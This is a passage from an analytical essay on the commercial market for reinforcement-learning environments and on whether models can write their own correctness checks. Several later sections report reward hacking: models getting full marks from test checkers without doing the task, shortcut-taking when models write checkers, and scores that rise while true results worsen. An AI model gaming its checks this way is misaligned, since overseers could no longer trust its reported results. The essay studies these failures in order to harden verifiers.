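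Barber and Denain spoke to nine of the 18 people and got written answers from the other nine. Nearly all were anonymous, and they worked at start-ups that sell environments, at the largest laboratories and at newer, smaller ones. Barber and Denain don't say how many people came from each group or how they chose them. Founders who sell environments have a reason to say that good ones are scarce. The most reliable figures are those that both a buyer and a seller gave, such as the $200 to $2,000 range for a task.

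### Who builds them

Specialist start-ups are the newest suppliers. Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 of them in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and focused on one to three customers. Some hire developers abroad to copy the interfaces of shopping and delivery sites, while others, such as Mechanize, concentrate on programming tasks.

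Older data companies, including Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Turing, used to sell mainly human ratings and human-written examples, and now sell environments too. Their advantage is a large pool of workers; as one founder told Barber and Denain, "they have the guys". Scale AI, once among the largest of these companies, wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects included environments (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*).

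Laboratories also have their own teams that build tasks, and one founder had noticed "substantially more in-housing". A laboratory that builds its own tasks avoids paying the supplier's margin and keeps its training priorities secret. In some fields, such as AI research, its own staff are the experts.

Software companies know how their products behave in unusual cases, and copies made from screenshots miss that behavior. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has partnerships with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think such partners often help to build tasks or environments, but they don't know the terms. Other companies resist, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent.

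Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic and OpenAI follow different strategies when buying environments. In their view, Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, is often a start-up's first customer, and wants enough suppliers to turn some environments into a cheap commodity. They believe OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more overall, and is building its own team to replace some of those suppliers. They name few sources for these beliefs.

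### What the money buys

One founder told Barber and Denain that contracts are often worth seven figures a quarter, while a researcher at a newer laboratory had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. At the usual price of a task, the smaller contracts would each cover 150 to 2,500 tasks.

The price of a simulated application depends on how closely it matches the original. Kourabi and Patel put a simple copy of a website at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, which would cost several million dollars. A careful copy of a product as complex as Slack, the workplace messaging service, costs about $300,000. A laboratory can reuse either copy for later models and run hundreds of tasks in it. If each supports 200 tasks, the simple copy adds $100 to the cost of a task and the careful one adds $1,500.

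Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive license, so suppliers with few customers earn more by selling exclusively. For example, if a supplier can license a set of tasks to laboratories for $100,000 each or sell it to one of them for $450,000, licensing earns more only with five or more customers. Kourabi and Patel report that most start-ups with one to three customers sell exclusively.

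Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, described its business to company founders in *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the transcript of a talk at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Newer laboratories tend to buy ready-made data that Mercor sells to several customers, while the largest order tasks made for them alone. Foody gave a price range of $50 to $10,000 per task. A task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before its margin.

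Foody also said that some large laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month, and gave $2,000 as an example price. At that price and volume, one laboratory would spend $1.2 billion a year, and two would spend more than the $2 billion annual rate that Mercor's revenue passed in June 2026. So either the average price must be much lower or very few laboratories buy on that scale.

Even the largest of these sums is small compared with the cost of computing. ForkLog, a news site relaying other press reports, says that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. On these numbers, OpenAI's planned spending on experts and environments in 2025 was about a tenth of its spending on research computing.

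### The market during 2026

Investors put a good deal of money into the field in 2026, and the largest data company bought one of the start-ups.

| Month | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March | Deeptune | raised $43 million |
| July | Bespoke Labs | announced $40 million from two rounds |
| July | Mercor | bought Deeptune for an undisclosed price |
| October | Halluminate | announced $30 million |
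| November | Mercor | raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation |

Mercor was already a customer of Deeptune, which makes copies of the software that office workers use, when it bought the company. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that Foody had invested his own money in Deeptune in March, largely with a purchase in mind. Mercor's experts write tasks and checkers, and models attempt the tasks in Deeptune's software. Foody explained the deal in his announcement by writing that "the constraint has shifted to the environments themselves".

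The November round doubled Mercor's valuation from October 2025. Part of the money was for buying employees' shares, and the company hasn't said how much. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) lists Nvidia, Salesforce and Zoom among the investors. Mercor plans to sell to ordinary companies as well as laboratories, and builds each customer a benchmark based on that customer's standards. Adarsh Hiremath, the other chief executive, argues that a model with good public scores can still fail on a particular company's systems, policies and unusual cases. He has an interest in saying so, but it also follows from Zave and Jackson's account, in which a specification works only together with true knowledge of the place where the software will run.

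Bespoke Labs builds simulated firms with code, support tickets, email and chat messages. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, notes that the company's investors include people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

Halluminate, a nine-person company, makes environments for financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that four of the five leading American laboratories with closed models are paying customers. In one of its benchmark tasks, an agent has to mark up a contract document using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The terms change along the way, so the agent must find the latest instructions and leave the other provisions alone. Seven leading models attempted 88 tasks about company acquisitions, and the best averaged 51%.

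Wu estimates that his environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training. If the cost of writing a task rose at the same rate, a $2,000 task would cost $8,000 after 12 to 16 months. Nobody outside the company has checked his estimate, and he has a commercial interest in it because he sells complex environments. Some increase in complexity is plausible, though, because a model learns nothing from tasks it always passes.

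### What the experts do

Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford University, writes and grades this material for Mercor. Gold describes her work in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN report from February 2026.

1. Chiao starts from cases in her own practice and writes questions about them. Some come from a patient's side, such as whether a child with a fever should see a doctor. Others use the medical jargon of an intake form.
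2. Experts in the field consult each other and write a rubric.
3. They grade the model's answers against the rubric, and training pushes the model towards answers that earn good grades.
4. When Chiao finds an answer misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she writes a better one.

She specifies in the first two steps and judges in the last two. The model sometimes gives answers she wouldn't have thought of, so a rubric listing only her own answers would reject some good ones. She also relies on a "gut feeling" that comes from sitting with a patient and noticing what the history and laboratory results leave out, and a written case can't include those details unless its author recorded them.

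In his talk, Foody describes how lawyers build a larger task. A lawyer from a big firm writes up a scenario from a real project and outlines its emails, messages and files. Language models help produce these documents, which appear in copies of Google's office applications. The lawyer adds a question, such as how the maximum total liability of an oil tanker company compares with that of an energy company, and a rubric for the answer. Foody says that training an openly available model, GLM 4.7, on 1,800 of Mercor's tasks raised its score on corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%, using about $500,000 of computing. Mercor produced both the tasks and the measurement. The computing came to about $278 per task, so if the tasks cost $1,500 each to write, the experts' time cost more than five times as much.

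Large projects divide the work further. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* follows Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa who works for Mercor in the evenings. Her team of 40 writes tasks from fictional cases, such as preparing the social history of a pupil who needs a special education plan. The file for that case contains interviews with the parent and child, school records and a medical report. Hundreds of people work on the project, including another team that reviews the model's answers.

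Katya, a writer using a pseudonym, joined a similar project, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a report by the American journalist Josh Dzieza. Several hundred people were writing questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Managers called the customer only "the client" and didn't tell her whose model it was or what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and Mercor soon cancelled it.

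Someone in Katya's position can't ask the customer which of two reasonable answers it would prefer. Dividing a task among teams also gives them more chances to misunderstand each other, as in the spacecraft projects Lutz studied. It is unknown whether these problems make the finished rubrics worse, because neither article compares the results of such projects with those of better-informed ones.

Sometimes experts can't agree on a standard. Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Foody told Gold that people disagree about what is funny and that the company would need experts who understood humour in different places. The comedians could presumably judge jokes well, but their rubrics described one group's taste.

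### From general raters to specialists

Foody says the move to specialists came in about 2024. Before that, data companies hired large numbers of people to write example answers and choose between a model's responses. Laboratories then began asking for software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers who could write tests. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies pay professionals to write criteria because no objective test shows whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good.

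Pay in 2026 differs widely between general and specialist work. The table combines figures from the Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* in Dagens PS, the Emirati article *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* in Al Bayan, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Average AI trainer, from Mercor's summary of job-site data | $31 |
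| General tasks at Mercor, such as reviewing search results | about $50 |
| Average at Mercor | $105–125, depending on the source |
| Lawyers, in Mercor's advertisements | $60–150 |
| Doctors, in Mercor's advertisements | $110–250 |
| Management consultants and investment bankers, in Surge AI's advertisements | $300–500 |
| Lawyers, in the highest recent advertisements | $400 |

Advertised rates are meant to attract applicants, and many people earn less. An Italian lawyer quoted by Dagens PS says his assignments start at about $80 an hour. Pay has fallen on some projects. In *An Existential Threat to Organized Labor's Ability to Help People*, a commentary on Dzieza's report, Nolan mentions workers whose rate for the same tasks dropped from $30 to $16 an hour. A communications expert in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* says the client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for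 work that ran over, while the number of workers tripled.

These figures fit a market that pays more for specialists and less for general raters, but they don't establish that the pay gap has grown. They come from different companies and dates, and none follows the same jobs from 2024 to 2026. Scale AI's decline is also poor evidence of the shift. Kourabi and Patel say that several laboratories mostly stopped using Scale after Meta invested in it because they didn't want Meta to see which data they were buying. General rating also continues. In her next job for Mercor, Katya judged how well a chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable.

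Specialists may not be needed for long in any one field. Al Bayan describes a speech consultant whose model learned from her corrections so quickly that within weeks it relied on her less. Dagens PS reports that the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who works for Surge AI, writes problems he is sure no model will solve within two years, then sees ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. The problems he can write no longer challenge the model, even though his knowledge of mathematics is as accurate as before.

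Even so, most of the money still pays for people's time. In February, Mercor was paying experts more than $1 million a day, and its annualised revenue was over $500 million. By September it was paying them more than $4 million a day, and its annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June. Both times, payments to experts came to about 73% of revenue. The figures are Mercor's own and approximate, but they suggest that the growth came mainly from selling more expert work.

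### What buyers and sellers say is scarce

"Maintaining quality while scaling is the number one bottleneck that people see," one founder told Barber and Denain. The founder said finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. A researcher at a newer laboratory agreed that managing them is hard, because contractors need motivation and someone has to make sure they are qualified and aren't having a language model do the work. This researcher doesn't sell environments, so the complaint carries more weight than a founder's.

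Foody disagrees about the supply of experts. He claims, according to Dagens PS, that laboratories want three to four times as much as Mercor can deliver. Both accounts could be true if Mercor can recruit people faster than it can organise them and check their work. Foody also has an interest in describing demand as larger than supply.

The interviewees said that building environments is mostly engineering, while writing tasks takes different skills. For writing tasks, one founder rated domain knowledge and skill at prompting models above machine-learning skill. Others wanted people who know how customers use the tools, and one thought a heavy user of a coding assistant might know a model's limits better than an AI researcher. These remarks are consistent with Lutz's finding that engineers mostly lacked knowledge about the hardware and about other teams' assumptions.

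This partly supports the claim that specification is the bottleneck. If suppliers could easily produce correct checkers, quality wouldn't limit how many tasks they sell. Foody gives a reason why checkers in particular are hard to get right. Whoever writes a rubric for a slide deck has to foresee perhaps ten good ways to make it and dozens of possible mistakes, while a rater has to judge only the slides in front of them.

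But much of the difficulty the interviewees describe has little to do with writing specifications. A company that employs thousands of raters also has to motivate them and catch the ones who cheat. Quality control consists largely of judging. Foody says Mercor has a model attempt a task ten times, scores the attempts with the rubric, then uses automated checks and human reviewers to see whether the scores are right. Barber and Denain say a second person may also try to solve a task without seeing the solution, to make sure it is possible. Good quality control is therefore scarce partly because too few people can judge particular attempts reliably.

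Pay doesn't separate specifying from judging either. Al Bayan describes a Mercor advertisement offering a psychiatry expert up to $350 an hour to write clinical scenarios and also evaluate a model's answers against medical standards. If the ability to specify were much scarcer than the ability to judge, companies would probably advertise the work separately and pay more for specifying. In this advertisement, as in Chiao's work, the same expert does both, and the company pays for knowledge of the field.

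## Whether models can write the checks themselves

Mercor pays about 73% of its revenue to the experts who write and grade its tasks. If models could do that work, specifying correctness could be hard without being a scarce human skill, and people might write checks only temporarily. Models already write tests, solutions and whole environments in large numbers. Whether they can replace the experts depends on how good those checks are and what the models can compare them with.

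### Building a task from a merged change

The largest automated collections start from software that people have already repaired. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qwen Team turns pull requests into tasks without anyone handling each one.

1. A language model splits an accepted change into the fix and the tests that came with it. The pipeline drops changes without tests.
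2. An agent receives the project with the new tests but without the fix. It installs the software the project needs and writes a script that reports a pass or a fail. The script can run the programmers' tests or, if those are awkward to run, tests that the agent writes itself.
3. The pipeline runs the script on the faulty code and on the repaired code. The script has to fail the first time and pass the second, and the agent revises it until it does or runs out of turns.
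4. Another check, also run by a model, rejects scripts that only search the source files for certain text, because code can contain the expected words and still not work.

Suppose a project's median function returned the upper of the two middle numbers until a programmer fixed it. Step 3 would treat three possible tests as follows.

| Test | Faulty code | Repaired code | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
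| The median of 1, 2, 3 is 2 | passes | passes | no |
| The median of 4, 1, 3, 2 is 2.5 | fails | passes | yes |
| The same, calling the function by a name that the fix introduced | fails | passes | yes |

The last test would reject every correct function with a different name. A test that fails before the fix and passes after it detects that particular fix, but may still reject other correct ones. The Qwen Team acknowledge in *The Verification Horizon* that the procedure doesn't guarantee that the tests match the instruction, so they filter the results with their model judge of task quality.

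The team started with 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and ended with 807,693 tasks. At $200 each, the bottom of the usual price range, that many tasks would cost about $160 million. Other projects also keep only about 2% of what they collect. *SWE-Next* (2026) got 2,308 tasks from 102,582 candidate changes, partly because it accepts only changes that improve the test results without breaking anything. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), which uses separate agents to prepare the environment, the tests and the description, got 100,000 tasks from 6 million pull requests.

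Models sometimes take shortcuts when they write checkers, as they do when they solve tasks. On 320 pull requests set aside for testing, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a script that distinguished faulty from repaired code in 85.0% of cases, or 77.8% without the scripts that only searched for text. A smaller model that the Qwen Team trained for this job scored 82.5%, or 78.4% without those scripts. The team uses the same model to split the changes, write the scripts and look for shortcuts, so a blind spot could affect all three steps.

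### Generating problems from a program

Each merged change yields one task, but a single program can generate as many problems as training needs. In *RLVE*, Zeng and colleagues give every environment a question template, a generator that fills it in at a chosen difficulty, and a program that scores the answer. One of their environments teaches calculus. With a simple function, it works like this:

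1. The generator makes up a function, such as x² + 3x.
2. It differentiates the function, which is a mechanical procedure, and asks the model for a function whose derivative is 2x + 3.
3. The scoring program checks whether the answer corresponds to the original function. The environment never has to solve the harder problem of working backwards from the derivative.
4. Once the model gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right, the generator adds harder ones, in this case by using larger functions.

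The scoring program should also accept x² + 3x + 5, because differentiating removes the 5. If the program's author forgets this, the environment will reject correct answers to an unlimited number of problems.

Zeng and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 400 such environments, and its average score on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the model's original training instead raised the score by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing. The method generates problems automatically, but people built all 400 environments, including the checkers, by hand. It works only in subjects where a program can generate problems and check their answers.

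### How often model-written tests are wrong

Rajan measured the quality of model-written tests while trying to repair the SWE-bench Verified tasks he had found to be hackable. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote new tests, each meant to reject a particular wrong patch. Rajan first ran every test on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on that solution, so they would have rejected a correct patch. One test expected a function that encodes special characters to decode them. Others called functions or imported code incorrectly.

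Rajan discarded the failing tests and asked a model to judge whether each remaining test would catch the wrong patch it was written for. Of the judge's claims that a test would catch its patch, 42 could be checked by running the test, and 16 of those (38%) were wrong. In each of the 16 cases, the test accepted the wrong patch as well as the reference. In a run that kept the failing tests, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Eight tasks are too few for a reliable rate, and Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model.

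Newer models wrote the tests in *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the Chinese company Baidu. Each model received a description of a fault and the faulty code, and wrote tests for the repair. The researchers ran these tests on the reference fix and on other patches written by AI systems. Across 619 tasks, 27,749 of these patches were correct and 54,830 were incorrect. The strictest measure counts a task only if the tests recognise the reference fix, accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one.

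| Model | Recognises the reference fix | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Meets all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |

The 9.21% is the best result among the 12 systems tested, although its lead over the other two models in the table isn't statistically significant. The measure is demanding because a task has about 133 patches on average. Tests that judged each patch correctly 99% of the time, independently, would get all of them right on only 26% of tasks. The researchers had also removed tasks whose faults were easy to reproduce.

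The middle columns may matter more for training. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught most of the incorrect patches but also rejected half of the correct ones. On DeepSWE's long programming tasks, they rejected 97% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 34% of the correct ones. On a collection of repairs in several programming languages, they rejected 83% of the incorrect patches and accepted 79% of the correct ones. The collections differ in more than length, so this is only weak evidence that longer tasks are harder for models to check.

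This study counts a patch as correct if it passes the project's official tests, but those tests can also be wrong. In one task, a web server has to accept several network addresses in a setting. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but the model's tests ignored it. The model's tests also required an error if the setting was empty, which the official tests don't require. The fault report covers neither the order nor an empty setting, so it doesn't show which tests were right. Because the official tests define what is correct, they automatically get a perfect score, so the study can't show whether people write better tests than models.

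Models can also write postconditions, rules that a program's output has to satisfy for any input. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by models caught only one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a standard collection from large Java projects, though these included some that Daikon, a well-known older tool, had missed. GPT-4's postconditions were much sounder and more complete than GPT-3.5's, which suggests that better models write better specifications.

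### Repairs that held up

A high error rate matters less if a program can test each check and discard the bad ones. If each test a model writes has a 40% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five will work.

Rajan later extended his audit of the SWE-smith training data and found 324 patches that had passed their tests but that models judged to be wrong fixes. For 290 of them, his system produced a test that the reference passes and the wrong patch fails, and he confirmed both results by running the code. For the other 34, no test met both conditions. The system also found such tests for all nine wrong fixes in NVIDIA's training data. These results don't conflict with the 61.9%, because that figure counts individual tests, while the 290 counts patches for which at least one test worked.

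Each of these new tests rejects one wrong patch and accepts one correct solution, but it could still reject other correct solutions, as GPT-5.6 Sol's tests often did.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to guard against this. They used a five-step method to investigate whether a weaker model, given enough computing power, could make checkers withstand a stronger model.

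1. Move the checker into a separate environment that the model being tested can't change, and copy across only the files that its answer needs.
2. Have a model that can read the checker look for a way to get full marks without doing the task.
3. If it succeeds, have another model change the checker to block that method.
4. Accept the change only if a review finds that it hasn't weakened the task's requirements, all the known honest solutions still pass, and a model working from the instruction alone can still solve the task.
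5. Attack the new version, and repeat for up to 15 rounds.

GPT-5.6 Luna attacked and repaired 102 of Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks. Stronger models then attacked the repaired tasks. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 | Original checkers | After separation | After all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
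| Attacks guided by published weaknesses | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks by a model that can read the checker | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

For attacks without hints, about 40 of the 58 points of improvement came from moving the checker. The later rounds helped more against an attacker that could read the checker, but nearly two-thirds of its attempts still succeeded.

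The attacks that still worked without hints were concentrated in a few tasks. Opus 5 succeeded at least once on 18 of the 102 tasks, and on those about two-thirds of its attempts worked. Training on such a task would reward the same shortcut repeatedly, so the remaining weaknesses are more serious than they appear from the average success rate of 12.1%.

When the researchers left out step 4, attacks succeeded slightly less often, but the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. One repair worked with all 11 known solutions to its task but left out a file that a new, legitimate solution needed. The model working from the instruction alone exposed the mistake.

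The team's evidence concerns evaluation, and they leave using the method in training for later work. They cite an August 2026 Anthropic post for the claim that hackable environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour in models. Xiaomi's "hack agent" for MiMo-V2.6, which looks for leaks before training, has a similar purpose.

### What people still supply

Every one of these methods depends on something outside the model that writes the checks.

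| Method | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Building tasks from merged changes | a repair that a project's maintainers had accepted |
| Generating problems from a program | scoring programs that people wrote |
| Rajan's repair tests | the reference solution |
| Hardening by attack and repair | the original instruction and known honest solutions |

Training models to write better tests has the same dependence. In *CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model learns to write unit tests through reinforcement learning. In the basic version, a test that crashes scores −2, and one that disagrees with a known correct program scores −1.5. A test that passes earns up to 1 point, depending on how much of the program's code it runs. A test could therefore earn the full point by running the median function on many lists and checking only that each result is a number, even though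 it would reject almost no wrong functions. The trained model's tests still helped to pick the best of several candidate programs, so it evidently didn't learn to write only tests this weak.

The Baidu researchers instead gave a model examples of good test-writing to imitate, choosing them by how well the tests separated correct patches from incorrect ones. The share of tasks that met all three conditions rose from 1.29% to 3.88%, and the model's average score on SWE-bench Verified, which measures software repair, rose from 67.53% to 71.84%. Choosing the examples required patches that the official tests had already sorted into correct and incorrect.

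These methods need far less human work per task. A programmer who fixed a bug in 2022 made one decision about what the software should do, and a lab can now use that decision to score thousands of attempts without further work from the programmer. If models come to write most of the changes that projects accept, the only human contribution to such a task may be the maintainer's approval.

### When there is no reference solution

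For a new kind of task, a model can write the instruction, the solution and the tests together. They will usually be consistent, but they may all contain the same mistake. Suppose a model takes the median of an even-length list to be the upper of the two middle numbers. It writes a reference function that returns this number and a test that requires 3 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2. An empty function fails the test and the reference function passes, so the test satisfies every automatic condition.

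If this test is used to train a model that makes the same mistake in five of eight attempts, those five pass and each gets a weight of +0.77. The two correct functions and the one that forgets to sort fail, and each gets −1.29. A mistake that affected most attempts will tend to spread to all of them, while the recorded scores steadily improve. None of the studies above trained a model on checks written without a reference. In the closest experiment, by Plesner and colleagues, a small model predicted whether programs would pass. The scores it gave kept rising while the trained model's true results got worse.

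If a formal specification is derived from a program, proving that the program satisfies it doesn't show that the program does what the user wanted. In *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025), models write formal specifications for existing code, and Dafny checks that the code satisfies them. The researchers produced 20,000 annotated functions without anyone writing individual specifications. They note that two computer scientists can take about 220 hours to annotate 50 entry-level programs by hand. But a median function that wrongly returns the upper of the two middle numbers would satisfy a specification that describes that behavior. Yan and colleagues therefore propose that a model separately translate the user's request into a formal specification, and that a program check whether the two specifications are equivalent.

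Comparing independent versions exposes mistakes they don't share. If two models read Lahiri's request to remove duplicates differently, their disagreement reveals the ambiguity, but only the person who made the request can say which answer they wanted. If both models misread it in the same way, the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

People write faulty checks too. An AI-assisted review found errors in FrontierMath that its expert authors and reviewers had missed. To replace a person's checks, a model's checks only need to be at least as good. This seems most likely for a question like the median, where models can look up or derive the accepted definition. It is less likely for the simulated shop, because the real shop holds large refunds for a manager's approval and a model can't work out a company's policy from general knowledge.

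In such cases, the model could draft the checker and ask someone at the company about the points it can't settle. TiCoder needed only two verdicts from a user to single out the correct median functions. That is far less work than writing a test suite, but the user had to know the right answer.
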